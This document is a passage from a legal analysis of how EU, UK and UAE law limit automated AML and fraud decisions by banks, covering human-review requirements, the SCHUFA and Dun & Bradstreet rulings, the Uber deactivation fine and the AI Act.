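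The regulation uses a different phrase for information-sharing partnerships, whose members may pass on AI output only if the process that produced it was subject to "adequate human oversight". A committee that approves the model and tests samples could provide oversight of a process. The requirement for human intervention in a decision is harder to meet that way, because it applies to the individual customer. This is the clearest textual difference from Nigeria's standards, under which a firm may only have to show that it oversees the model.

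The regulation doesn't specify when a person must intervene. "Subject to" could mean that a person must act before the decision takes effect, or only that a person must be able to correct it afterwards. The difference is small for an acceptance, since the bank can still close the account. But a rejected applicant has no account in the meantime, so a later review limits how long a mistake lasts without ensuring that the original decision was accurate.

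### Explanation, challenge and the ban on disclosure

The tipping-off rule in Article 73 limits the third condition. The true explanation for Rahman's freeze is that the bank is assessing her payments for possible money laundering, and the rule forbids the bank to disclose this.

The exception in Article 76(5) covers decisions "in relation to a report". A narrow reading limits it to the decision to report, so Rahman could still demand an explanation of the freeze. A broad reading extends it to every restriction linked to a report. The narrow reading fits the wording of the third condition better, because a freeze is a separate decision from a report. It would help Rahman little in practice, though, since Article 73 would still keep the main content out of the explanation.

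Decisions should be easier to explain when the bank suspects nothing. If it refuses an applicant because the software could not read her passport, it can tell her so and let her send a better copy. The exception may still apply, because firms must also report suspicions that arise from an inability to complete due diligence. If the bank considers the unreadable passport suspicious rather than just badly photographed, it will explain much less to her.

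The bank may still ask Rahman about the money. A careful bank could use these requests to explain its decision, naming the missing documents without revealing its suspicions, which would give her something to answer. The regulation doesn't require this approach. It also sets no deadline for a challenge, gives no right to a second reviewer, and doesn't require the bank to release money while the challenge is pending.

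### LH v OTP banka: a list match in place of an assessment

In 2017 a man identified in court papers as LH tried to pay a bill in his wife's name from her account at OTP banka in Slovenia. The bank blocked the payment. It told his wife that it had adopted stricter anti-money-laundering measures, including compliance with restrictions from the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), and that LH was on an OFAC sanctions list. He later applied for a basic payment account of his own. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly case law digest June 2026* (2026), the bank refused without a written decision, and an employee said that the banking system did not allow an account in his name.

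The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Banking services* (2026) records that LH had never been convicted of the offence behind the listing, and that neither the United Nations, the EU nor Slovenia had sanctioned him. The match was correct because he was the person on the list, but the bank was wrong to treat it as conclusive.

The Court gave judgment in case C-81/24, *Jenec* (an invented name), on 11 June 2026. Any consumer legally resident in the EU has a right to a basic payment account, subject to the AML rules. Under those rules, a listing by a non-EU country does not by itself prohibit a bank from serving someone. The listing may be a risk factor that the bank has to take into account, in which case the bank must also consider the other relevant factors and apply stricter checks. A basic account has limited uses, which lowers the risk and counts in LH's favour. The bank may refuse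 only if, after this individual assessment, it concludes that it cannot manage the risk with measures proportionate to its nature and size. The Court left the local court in Maribor to decide whether OTP banka had made such an assessment.

The Advocate General, who advises the Court, had criticised the bank on similar grounds in September 2025. *Automating Financial Crime Compliance*, by the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, identifies two of the gaps: nothing indicated that opening the account would breach Slovenian AML rules, or that the bank could not carry out stricter checks on the customer.

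Even after the judgment, a bank that serves a person under US sanctions may get into trouble with the US authorities. Albrecht vom Kolke, Benson and colleagues (2026), in *European Court of Justice*, advise banks that take on such customers to put controls in place against this. But under the judgment, a bank may refuse a basic account because it finds that the account is likely to be used for money laundering, not because it fears US penalties.

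The lawyers, at the firm Skadden, also point out that the ruling is narrow. It covers any non-EU sanctions list, but only basic payment accounts for consumers. A consumer is someone acting outside their trade or profession, so the ruling would not cover Rahman if she wanted the account for her translation business.

The judgment interprets the older directive, which doesn't contain Article 76(5), and the Court did not require a human to make the assessment. The facts are still a good test of the new article. The 2022 refusal is on the article's list, so from July 2027 it would need meaningful human intervention. An employee was involved but could only pass on the system's restrictions, which would not be meaningful intervention under any sensible definition. The 2017 blocked payment came from an existing account, so the list doesn't explicitly include it. LH's wife, whom nobody appears to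 have suspected of anything, would have had the weaker claim to human intervention.

Firms often use software in place of judgement. According to Mason Hayes & Curran, the European Banking Authority found in July 2025 that more than half of the serious compliance failures reported to its database involved improper use of compliance technology. But the fines the law firm describes, against Bunq, Metro Bank and Starling Bank, were all for weak monitoring or screening, and none were for wrongly turning away a customer. A compliance officer who reads about these cases will conclude that wrongly refusing someone like LH is less risky for the bank than accepting a customer it should have refused.

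### AMLA's draft monitoring guidelines

AMLA could have used its guidelines to settle what Article 76(5) leaves open. It published a draft on 3 June 2026, under the regulation's provisions on monitoring existing customers, and took comments until 3 September. The law firm CMS's *AMLA publishes draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring under Article 26(5) AMLR* gave the fourth quarter of 2026 as the expected date for the final version. AMLA doesn't appear to have published one by early December, so everything that follows may change.

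The draft guideline encourages firms to consider machine learning and other advanced tools, with "effective human oversight, where needed". That wording lets firms judge when oversight is needed, but the regulation already requires human intervention for the decisions it lists. A guideline cannot override a regulation, so a bank could not rely on "where needed" to skip human intervention in an account closure. For holds and freezes, which the regulation doesn't list, the draft's weaker wording may be the only provision that applies.

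Firms must also be able to explain their tools to the authorities. According to CMS, they should be able to demonstrate a tool's role, functioning and outputs, test their monitoring regularly, and follow a documented validation process when they materially change its logic or methods.

The draft is looser than the Nigerian standards on closing alerts automatically. It allows a firm to let software close an alert if automated analysis finds no sign of suspicious or unusual activity and no other material risk indicator, without Nigeria's further conditions on the customer and the rule. The European approach would spare innocent customers more waiting, but it would depend heavily on the same software that raised the alert.

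The passage on restrictions matters most to customers. If a firm cannot get up-to-date information from a customer, it may temporarily suspend or restrict transactions before ending the relationship, provided it manages the crime risk effectively. This is kinder than immediate closure, because a customer who was abroad when the letters arrived can still provide the information. But ending the relationship requires human intervention, while suspension is not on the list of decisions that do. A bank could let its software suspend transactions for every customer whose documents are overdue, and involve a person only when it closes the accounts that are still suspended.

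### What the responses ask for

AMLA particularly welcomed comments from civil society in its *Consultation on the draft Guidelines on ongoing monitoring of a business relationship* (2026). Privacy First replied that the questions concerned only the firms and that AMLA had paid no attention to the customers they monitor. It noted that the passage on automated processes does not require human intervention to be meaningful. On suspensions, it wanted the firm to show that it had asked only for relevant information, explained why it needed it, allowed enough time and telephoned the customer if the answer was unsatisfactory. It also wanted the staff member to know the customer's type of business, and a remedy for customers who don't understand what the firm is doing.

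Privacy First's main demand, that AMLA prohibit automated risk profiling, goes much further. Privacy First argues that the systems discriminate and that nobody has shown they work. AMLA can hardly impose such a ban in a guideline when Article 76(5) expressly permits automated decisions. The demand is also hard to reconcile with Privacy First's repeated complaint in the same response that AMLA is exceeding its powers by adding rules to the regulation. The request about meaningful intervention avoids these problems because AMLA would only be repeating a word that the legislators have already used.

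Privacy First questions whether human intervention can work at all. It doubts that a person can assess a system's output when the question is whether someone is a criminal, and warns that people believe the computer, especially when its output matches their prejudices. If this is right, adding the word "meaningful" would achieve little, and only a ban or much narrower use of the software would protect customers.

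The industry's comments concern cost and flexibility, but some would also help customers. The Electronic Money Association, which represents payment firms such as PayPal, Revolut and Wise, points out in its *EMA response to Consultation Paper on the Draft Guidelines on ongoing monitoring* (2026) that AMLA has not defined how long a "temporary" suspension may last, and that this could lead to prolonged restrictions on customers. It agrees with Privacy First about this danger, but would let the time limit depend on the risk and the missing information, so customers would have no fixed date after which they could insist on getting their money.

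The association also wants AMLA to confirm that a firm may check payments after they have gone through, even if it is technically able to stop them first. Most payment firms already do this to avoid delaying legitimate payments while staff investigate alerts. This would help someone in Rahman's position because the transfer to her brother would arrive while the bank asked its questions, but it would also let a launderer's transfer through.

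The association and Accountancy Europe, which represents accountants, oppose any expectation that every firm should buy advanced tools. The payment firms add that a firm using a vendor's model should not need its source code, parameters or training data, as long as the firm understands the tool's assumptions and limits well enough to challenge its output. That standard is workable for explaining a system to a supervisor, but whether it lets a reviewer explain a particular freeze to the customer affected depends on what the vendor's screen shows for that customer.

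### Where the AI Act leaves these systems

The heaviest duties in the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, apply to "high-risk" systems. For banks, most of the relevant systems are listed in Annex III. Providers of a listed system must design it for human oversight and automatic logging, and people who suffer significant adverse effects from a decision based on its output can usually ask for an explanation.

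Most AML and fraud systems appear to fall outside that list. Its entry on essential services covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or that handle pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance, and it expressly excludes systems that detect financial fraud. AML monitoring needs no exception because it doesn't assess creditworthiness. The entry doesn't cover access to a bank account, though a person can live without a loan more easily than without an account. The biometric entry excludes systems that only confirm a claimed identity, such as software that compares an applicant's selfie with her passport.

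Another entry covers certain systems that law enforcement authorities use, or that others use on their behalf. Privacy First describes AML work as a public task the state has delegated to private firms, and on that view a bank's monitoring model resembles police software. The argument probably goes too far, because a bank monitors its customers under its own legal duty and doesn't exercise police powers.

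A bank could still bring a system onto the list by feeding its money-laundering score into lending decisions, because the combined system would then be assessing creditworthiness. This would also conflict with Article 76(4) of the AML regulation, which prohibits the use of AML data for commercial purposes.

The Act's ban on some forms of crime prediction deserves more attention from banks than the high-risk list. Since February 2025, it has prohibited using AI to predict that a person will commit a crime based solely on a profile or personality traits. The ban exempts systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to criminal activity. Rahman's alert is based on two actual payments, so it is less likely to fall under the ban than a score that rated her as a likely money launderer from her occupation and country alone.

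The AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start of the duties for Annex III systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so a bank with a listed system, such as a credit-scoring model, needs to check which date applies. Neither date affects unlisted monitoring models, for which the date to prepare for is 10 July 2027.

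## The SCHUFA ruling and the Uber fine: when a decision counts as automated

Article 76(5) of the AML regulation, which lists the decisions that require human involvement, applies only from July 2027. Until then, the main EU limit on automated restrictions is Article 22 of the GDPR, which will remain in force afterwards. It applies to companies of every kind, and the leading cases concern a credit agency, a mobile phone contract and a ride-hailing platform. None involves money laundering, so banks have to work out how far the reasoning applies to them.

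### The ban and its exceptions

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to decisions made entirely by software if those decisions have legal effects on them or affect them in a similarly significant way. This includes decisions based on profiling, which means using software to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability or behaviour. An AML risk score is a clear example.

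The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treats this right as a general ban. As it held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the case usually called SCHUFA, a firm can breach the ban even if nobody has invoked the right. A bank could therefore be in breach without having received a single complaint. The ban has three exceptions:

| Exception | Could an AML restriction rely on it? |
|---|---|
| The decision is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the customer | Doubtful, because a bank can run an account without letting software alone decide to freeze it |
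| EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards | Yes, if the law really does both |
| The customer has given explicit consent | Hardly ever, because a launderer could refuse, and consent is not free if nobody can get an account without it |

Recital 71, which explains Article 22, supports relying on authorisation by law. It gives fraud and tax-evasion monitoring as examples, and money laundering is closely related to both. But the recital refers to decisions that the law "expressly" authorises. A duty to monitor payments is not express permission to restrict customers without involving a person, although a bank could argue that a law forbidding it to carry out suspicious payments must allow it to use software, since staff could never check every payment in time. Article 76(5) will provide express permission from July 2027. Until then, a bank has to find both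 the permission and the safeguards in national law.

For decisions based on a contract or consent, Article 22(3) gives the customer at least the right to obtain human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. For decisions authorised by law, Article 22 requires only "suitable measures". The CJEU largely closed this gap in SCHUFA by holding that the authorising law must provide the same three rights, as well as measures to reduce errors and prevent discrimination.

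This could help customers whose accounts are frozen by software after July 2027. If a bank relies on Article 76(5) as the law that authorises an automated freeze, SCHUFA suggests that the customer must at least be able to have a person review it, even though Article 76(5) doesn't name freezes among the decisions that need human intervention. The bank could reply that the Court was discussing national laws, whereas the AML regulation has the same rank as the GDPR and is newer and more specific. A court would probably try to apply both regulations, since a right to review on request doesn't contradict anything in Article 76(5).

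Article 22(4) allows automated decisions to rely on sensitive data, such as religion or political opinions, only with safeguards and either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. A model that learns to treat regular donations to a mosque as a risk factor may break this rule, even if its data has no field for religion.

### How a credit score became a decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that sells information on people's creditworthiness. It scores people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether they will repay a loan, from how people with similar characteristics have behaved. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the company what data it held on her and told it to erase entries that she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it kept the individual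 factors and their weights secret and said its clients made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner in Hesse declined to intervene, so OQ went to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether the score was itself an automated decision.

On 7 December 2023 the CJEU ruled that calculating a credit score is itself a decision under Article 22 if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. It found the word "decision" broad enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. The scoring was plainly profiling, so software alone produced that result. The effect on OQ was significant because, according to the Wiesbaden court, banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was poor.

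The Court wanted to prevent a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not owe OQ the information that goes with automated decisions, and the lender could not provide it because lenders generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

After this ruling, a loan officer's signature is not enough to take a score outside Article 22. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, points out that the Court accepted the Wiesbaden court's description of lenders as relying strongly on the score. The Court set no percentage above which reliance becomes strong. *The Schufa ruling* (MediaLaws) notes that a score's legal effect depends mainly on the weight lenders give it. An agency can therefore fall under the ban because of how its clients use its scores, which it may be unable to observe.

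The ruling did not make credit scoring unlawful. The German court still had to decide whether national law contained a valid exception. It had serious doubts, because the German provision regulated how firms use scores but not how agencies calculate them.

### Closing accounts on a purchased score

Suppose a bank buys a financial crime score from a vendor that compiles news reports, company records and sanctions data. Scores run from 0 to 100, and the bank's policy is to close any account that scores above 90. An employee must sign off on each closure and has approved 498 of the last 500.

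This is very close to SCHUFA. The vendor's score is a decision about each customer, so the vendor needs an exception of its own. It may struggle to find one, because Article 22 lets a law authorise automated decisions only by firms subject to that law, and AML law mainly places duties on banks and other regulated firms. The vendor must also give information to customers who have probably never heard of it. The bank's employee adds so little that the closure itself may also count as solely automated. If the customer had a basic payment account, the bank might also be repeating OTP banka's mistake of treating a list match as a substitute for an individual assessment.

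The analogy weakens if reviewers often disagree with the score. In the invented bank with 1,000,000 customers described earlier, reviewers upheld 1,809 of 10,890 flags, or 17%. Because most flags did not lead to a restriction, they did not determine the outcome the way SCHUFA's scores did. They would have if the reviewers had upheld every flag. The Court did not have to consider cases in between, so a bank whose reviewers uphold 60% of flags cannot be sure whether those flags count as automated decisions.

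The vendor's role also matters. A credit agency calculates scores from its own records for many clients, whereas many AML vendors only supply software, which the bank runs on its own customers' data with its own thresholds. The vendor then usually acts on the bank's instructions, and the bank is responsible for both the score and the restriction, so the Court's concern about a gap between two companies doesn't arise. The bank could argue that its internal score is only a preparatory step before an analyst decides. That is convincing if the analyst investigates, as somebody should have done before freezing the account of Nadia Rahman, the translator with the inheritance, but an analyst who follows the score every time contributes no more than the lenders in SCHUFA did.

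Finally, if a high score only means that the bank asks for fresh documents every year instead of every three, the effect on the customer is probably too small for Article 22 to apply, even if the bank follows the score every time.

### How much of the logic a customer may see

A right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who doesn't know the reasons for it. In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the CJEU considered how much a firm must explain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. The information the agency later gave her indicated very good credit, so it could not explain the refusal.

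An expert working for a Vienna court proposed that the agency disclose CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores the agency had calculated under the same rule over a year, so that CK could check hers.

The CJEU instead requires the company to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a way that lets the customer understand which of her data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would meet this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of a system does not excuse a company from explaining it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result.

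The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access to information if disclosure would reveal a trade secret. A company that believes the information is protected must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the customer may see. A bank therefore cannot refuse to explain a decision simply by claiming that its vendor's model is secret, and it needs a contract that lets it obtain an explanation from the vendor.

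If software held Rahman's transfer, the bank might meet this standard by telling her that she sent 75% of a large deposit abroad within a day, and that the system would have let the payment through if she had waited two weeks. That explanation would be clear and useful to her, but just as useful to a launderer. The judgment doesn't settle what happens when secrecy is meant to prevent crime. The GDPR allows EU or national law to restrict customers' rights for such purposes if the restriction is necessary and proportionate, and banks will rely on the tipping-off rule.

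The Court's solution for trade secrets could still be a good model. Rahman would not see the threshold, but an independent authority could check whether the bank had a sensible reason to stop her payment. For this to work, the law would have to let the bank show the authority material covered by the tipping-off rule.

### The fine on Uber

On 17 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts. According to Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, it is the second-largest GDPR fine so far. The case began when 171 French drivers turned to the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, which complained to the French data protection authority, CNIL, in 2020. The Dutch authority led the investigation because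 Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software monitored drivers' behaviour and passengers' ratings. It temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud, such as taking unnecessary detours to raise fares or accepting trips they didn't intend to complete. Drivers with low ratings faced temporary suspension and sometimes permanent removal. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) records that the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. The decisions affected drivers significantly because a driver with a blocked account couldn't earn money through Uber.

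The authority therefore did not have to judge whether a hurried or poorly informed reviewer had done enough. The fine shows that suspending people's accounts without review can be very expensive, but it is little help in judging the more common case in which a bank employee spends two minutes on a file.

The authority also found that Uber had not adequately informed drivers that software was making these decisions, or how it made them. According to PPC Land (2026), a marketing trade publication, telling drivers that their account has been deactivated does not meet the duty to inform them. Drivers were entitled to meaningful information about the logic involved and the possible consequences.

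Uber has appealed. It told Reuters that its policies include human review and ways to dispute a suspension, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. The authority disputes that last claim for deactivations over low ratings. Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because only a few drivers were affected, citing 126 in Europe who lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure covers only one year and excludes suspensions for suspected fraud, which are the most relevant to banks. The authority has not published the total number of drivers affected.

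The fine may be reduced or annulled on appeal. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis that found close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in announced GDPR fines had been annulled or was under challenge. Uber's fine is about 1.85% of its 2025 turnover. The maximum is 4%, which would be €400 million for a bank with a turnover of €10 billion. Unlike the AML fines described earlier, the Uber decision gives compliance officers a reason to worry about restricting the wrong customer, although it comes from a different regulator and concerns a different industry.

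### What carries over to a bank, and what AML law changes

Uber's suspensions for suspected fraud closely resemble automated account freezes. In both cases, software acts on a suspicion, the firm regards the block as temporary, and any human review comes later. The Dutch decision suggests that a bank cannot avoid Article 22 just by calling a freeze temporary. While Rahman's account is frozen, she cannot pay her rent or use the fees her clients send. A one-hour hold on a single payment is less likely to count as a significant effect.

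Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said that Uber's decisions "should have been looked at first by a human being". This is true if no exception applies, because the automated decision is then unlawful from the start and a later review cannot make it lawful. If an exception applies, the software may act first, and the customer has the right to a review afterwards. A bank therefore needs to establish whether an exception applies before it designs the review.

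Banks are in a better position than Uber because AML law forbids them to carry out payments they find suspicious, whereas Uber was enforcing its own rules against detours. But authorisation under AML law should cover only restrictions that serve the law's purpose. A bank that automatically closes accounts because their alerts cost more to investigate than the accounts earn is making a commercial decision, and would have to justify it another way.

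The tipping-off rule limits the duty to inform customers less than banks may expect. It can prevent staff from telling Rahman why her account is frozen, but the bank can still tell all its customers in advance that software can hold payments and freeze accounts, what kinds of behaviour the software analyses, what the consequences may be, and how to ask for a person. The GDPR requires much of this information anyway when a firm makes decisions covered by Article 22. Since every customer receives the same notice, it doesn't reveal whether the bank has reported any of them.

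A paragraph in a privacy policy may not be enough to make the right to human intervention usable, however. PPC Land reports a survey by the Dutch authority in which nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know they had this right. Many customers will learn of it only if the bank mentions it when they phone about a blocked account.

### What makes a review real

European data protection authorities adopted guidelines on automated decisions in 2017 and revised them in February 2018. They require human involvement to be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If a person routinely applies the software's result without any real influence on it, the decision still counts as automated. In March 2025 the Dutch authority opened a consultation on its own draft guidance. According to PPC Land, the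 draft requires reviewers to have genuine authority to overrule the system and to use that authority when a case warrants it.

Banks often give reviewers more authority to restrict customers than to help them. If an analyst can freeze Rahman's account alone but needs a manager's approval to unfreeze it, freezing is the easier choice in a doubtful case. A real review requires someone who can release the money or quickly reach a colleague who can.

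A competent reviewer knows both how people launder money and how the software makes mistakes. A reviewer who has only worked with salaried customers may find a freelancer's irregular income suspicious. One who knows that the system flags any large deposit followed by a transfer will look for innocent explanations such as an inheritance or a house sale.

The relevant information includes the payments behind a score, the customer's history and any explanation she has given. For Rahman, the most important document is her father's will, which the bank will see only if somebody asks for it.

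The 2018 guidelines set no minimum time for a review, but a reviewer needs enough time to consider all the relevant data. An analyst who must clear 120 alerts in an eight-hour day has four minutes for each. That may be enough to see that Rahman's date of birth differs from that of someone on a sanctions list, but it is not enough to trace an inheritance. A bank should allow more time to review a freeze than a simple name match, and should not count hours spent waiting for a customer's documents against the analyst.

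Under the guidelines, firms should record in their impact assessments how much people contribute to a decision and at what stage. Recording how often reviewers disagree with the system goes further, but it follows from the GDPR's principle that firms must be able to demonstrate compliance. Suppose reviewers at the invented bank upheld 95% of its 10,890 flags. They would restrict about 10,346 customers. Only 900 of the flagged customers were launderers, so at least 9,446 restrictions would be wrong. A bank that knew most of its alerts were false could hardly present such a review as real.

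Frequent disagreement with the software doesn't prove that a review works either. Reviewers could meet any target for disagreement by clearing cases at random, which would help launderers. A fixed target would be a mistake anyway, because a better model should produce fewer wrong alerts for people to overturn. The bank also has to record the reviewer's reasons and have someone else check a sample of the decisions, including those where the reviewer agreed with the software.

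### The proposed change to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. The EU had not adopted the amendment by early December 2026. The proposal would turn Article 22 from a ban with exceptions into a list of conditions under which firms may automate decisions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, criticises this shift. The proposal would also let firms rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the same decision.

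The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, has been more cautious. Its first draft appeared to drop the change to the article's structure, which EDRi welcomed in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). A later Council draft from May, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), again describes Article 22 as a right but appears to keep the looser reading of the contract exception. The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October, the Council announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations with the European Parliament can begin only once it has its own position, which Rudl expected in February 2027 (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026).

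PPC Land suggests that the Uber case would have been different under the Commission's text. Uber could have argued more easily that its contracts with drivers justified automated suspensions, but it would probably still have had to inform the drivers and offer human review on request. For banks, the looser contract exception would matter mainly when software refuses new customers, but Article 76(5) will require human intervention in AML refusals from July 2027, whatever happens to Article 22. The proposal would have little effect on freezes that rely on authorisation by law, since it mainly loosens the exception for contracts.

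## The United Kingdom and the United Arab Emirates: human review at the customer's request

The EU bans fully automated decisions that significantly affect people unless an exception applies. The United Kingdom kept this rule after leaving the EU but has since replaced most of it with a more permissive one, which lets software restrict a customer and requires a person to review the decision if the customer asks. In February 2026, the central bank of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) published guidance that also relies on review at the customer's request, but the guidance isn't legally binding.

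### How Britain replaced the ban

Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, Britain's version of the EU privacy law, with Articles 22A to 22D. They took full effect on 5 February 2026 and don't apply to earlier decisions. Erskine-Fox (2026), in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, calls this a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

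The safeguards apply when a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone and no person had meaningful involvement in making it. The firm must then:

1. give the customer information about the decision;
2. let the customer make representations, which means giving their own view of it;
3. let the customer obtain human intervention;
4. let the customer contest the decision.

Under the parts of the old ban that survive, software alone may not make a significant decision using sensitive data, such as religion, except in two cases. The first is when the customer has explicitly consented. The second is when the decision serves a substantial public interest and is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law.

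The other surviving restriction, which is easier for a bank to overlook, concerns the lawful basis a firm needs for every use of personal data. The 2025 Act added a new basis, "recognised legitimate interests", which covers pre-approved purposes, including crime prevention, and doesn't require a firm to weigh the effect on the people concerned. But a firm that relies on this basis, even in part, may not leave a significant decision to software alone. A bank that automates account freezes therefore needs a different basis, such as its legal duties under AML law.

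Article 22C, which contains the four safeguards, has no exception for crime. The same section of the Act lets the police withhold the safeguards to avoid prejudicing an investigation, but only if they reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. Someone flagged by police software can therefore get a human review without asking for it or even knowing about the decision, while a bank's customer has to ask for one.

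A bank that wants to withhold information from a customer must rely on another rule, most obviously the criminal offence of tipping off. That offence limits what the bank may explain, but it doesn't obviously remove the customer's right to have a person review the case.

If both Houses of Parliament approve, the government can also specify what counts as meaningful involvement or as a significant effect without passing a new Act. It could, for example, declare that a two-hour fraud hold never has a significant effect.

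### What the regulator counts as meaningful involvement

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on the new articles on 31 March 2026. The guidance will inform a statutory code of practice on AI, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). The law firm Edwin Coe expected the final guidance later in 2026 (*AI and recruitment*), so the details may change.

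In *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the ICO asks for much the same kind of reviewer as the European guidelines of 2018, but it is more specific about timing. A person must be involved in every decision before the firm applies it, while it can still change, so spot checks don't count. Designing the system or entering the data doesn't count either. On this view, a committee that approves a type of automatic hold, as in Nigeria, has no meaningful involvement in any particular hold.

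The ICO lists an automated freeze on a bank account over possible fraud as an example of a decision that can be significant. Short holds are harder to classify. Most customers will barely notice a one-hour delay, but someone paying a deposit on a flat may lose the flat. The ICO advises firms to apply the safeguards to everyone unless they can confidently tell who will be significantly affected. A bank can rarely tell from a payment order how a delay would affect the customer, so under the draft it should treat most automated holds as significant.

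The ICO does not regard a system as making a decision if it merely applies a simple rule that a person has set, such as a shop's rule on which payment cards it accepts. A bank could argue that this puts its own rules outside the regime. The argument would be weak for a rule that holds any transfer of more than half of a recent deposit, because that rule treats a customer's behaviour as a sign of risk, while the shop's rule involves no judgement about the customer. It would be stronger for a rule that blocks an exact match with a UK sanctions list.

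Under the new articles, the safeguards available to Nadia Rahman, the translator whose account an analyst froze, depend on how the analyst reviewed her case. She has all four if the analyst only clicked a button, but Article 22C gives her none if the analyst examined the case properly, because a person was then meaningfully involved. She cannot see which happened, and the bank makes the first assessment. The ICO wants firms to record how the person was involved, which would let an investigator check. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently, so some firms will have got it wrong.

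### What the customer gets after an automated decision

The ICO distinguishes human involvement, which comes before a decision, from human intervention, which comes afterwards at the customer's request. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) applies similar standards to both. The reviewer who intervenes should have the original data and must also consider any new evidence from the customer.

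The ICO expects firms to explain the particular outcome, not just repeat their privacy policy. Firms should state which factors contributed to the outcome, whether they used profiling and whether data from another organisation influenced it. When they communicate the decision, they should also explain how to challenge it.

Firms should also monitor how often reviewers change decisions, since frequent reversals may indicate a fault in the system. A low number of reversals doesn't show that the system works, because reviewers see only the cases of customers who ask. If 40 of 2,000 customers ask for a review and the bank reverses two decisions, it has learned little about the other 1,960.

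### Closing an account: notice, reasons and exceptions

Separate rules protect customers whose accounts a firm closes, whether software or a person made the decision. The *Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* took effect on 28 April 2026. A bank or payment firm that ends an open-ended contract must give 90 days' notice. The notice must include reasons detailed enough for the customer to understand the closure, instructions for complaining to the firm, and details of any right to go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, a free alternative to the courts.

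The new notice applies only to contracts made on or after that date. If Rahman had opened a British account in December 2025, she would generally get the older two months' notice and no statutory right to detailed reasons. The protection will spread slowly because many people keep the same account for decades.

The firm doesn't have to give any notice if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has used, is using or will use the account in connection with a serious crime, such as money laundering or fraud. It also doesn't have to give notice if it cannot complete the customer due diligence that the law requires. So if Rahman fails to explain her 60,000 euros, the bank may be able to rely on either exception.

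When a bank does not have to send a notice, it also does not have to give reasons or refer the customer to the ombudsman, because both are part of the notice. Customers who abuse bank staff are treated better, since the bank can close their accounts without waiting 90 days but normally still has to send a notice with reasons. There is a good case for withholding the reasons from a customer suspected of laundering. The case for withholding the ombudsman's details is weaker, because they reveal nothing about an investigation.

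The regulations have more careful rules for refusals of basic bank accounts. The bank can withhold its reasons if giving them would be unlawful, but any refusal notice it sends must explain how to complain and mention the ombudsman. None of these provisions sets a time limit for a freeze. Freezing an account without closing it doesn't trigger the 90 days, and it may similarly fall outside the EU's list of decisions that need human intervention.

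### What the ombudsman's figures show

The ombudsman can examine a restriction even if a person imposed it, so it is the more important route for a customer in Rahman's position. According to Today in the Markets' *‘Debanking’ complaints to UK financial ombudsman surge*, the ombudsman received almost 3,900 complaints about account closures in one earlier financial year, up 44% from the year before. It decided 36% of cases in the customer's favour, up from less than 30% in the previous three years.

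That is a high rate for decisions that banks have usually already defended once. It doesn't mean that 36% of all closures are wrong, because people with a strong case may be more likely to complain, and the ombudsman can uphold a complaint over a bank's poor handling of a justified closure.

More recent totals are less useful. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year* (2026) gives 32,900 complaints about current accounts in 2025–26 and an uphold rate of 30% across all products. But Radmore (2026) notes in *FOS publishes latest complaints figures* that half of the current-account complaints concern fraud and scams. Many of those customers probably complained that the bank did too little to stop a payment.

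### The UAE's guidance note

The Central Bank of the UAE (CBUAE, 2026) announced its guidance note on consumer protection and AI on 23 February 2026. It applies to all financial institutions the central bank licenses. The law firm Hadef & Partners' *AI in Banking & Finance in the UAE* (2026) stresses that the note isn't legally binding, but that institutions should expect supervisors to raise it.

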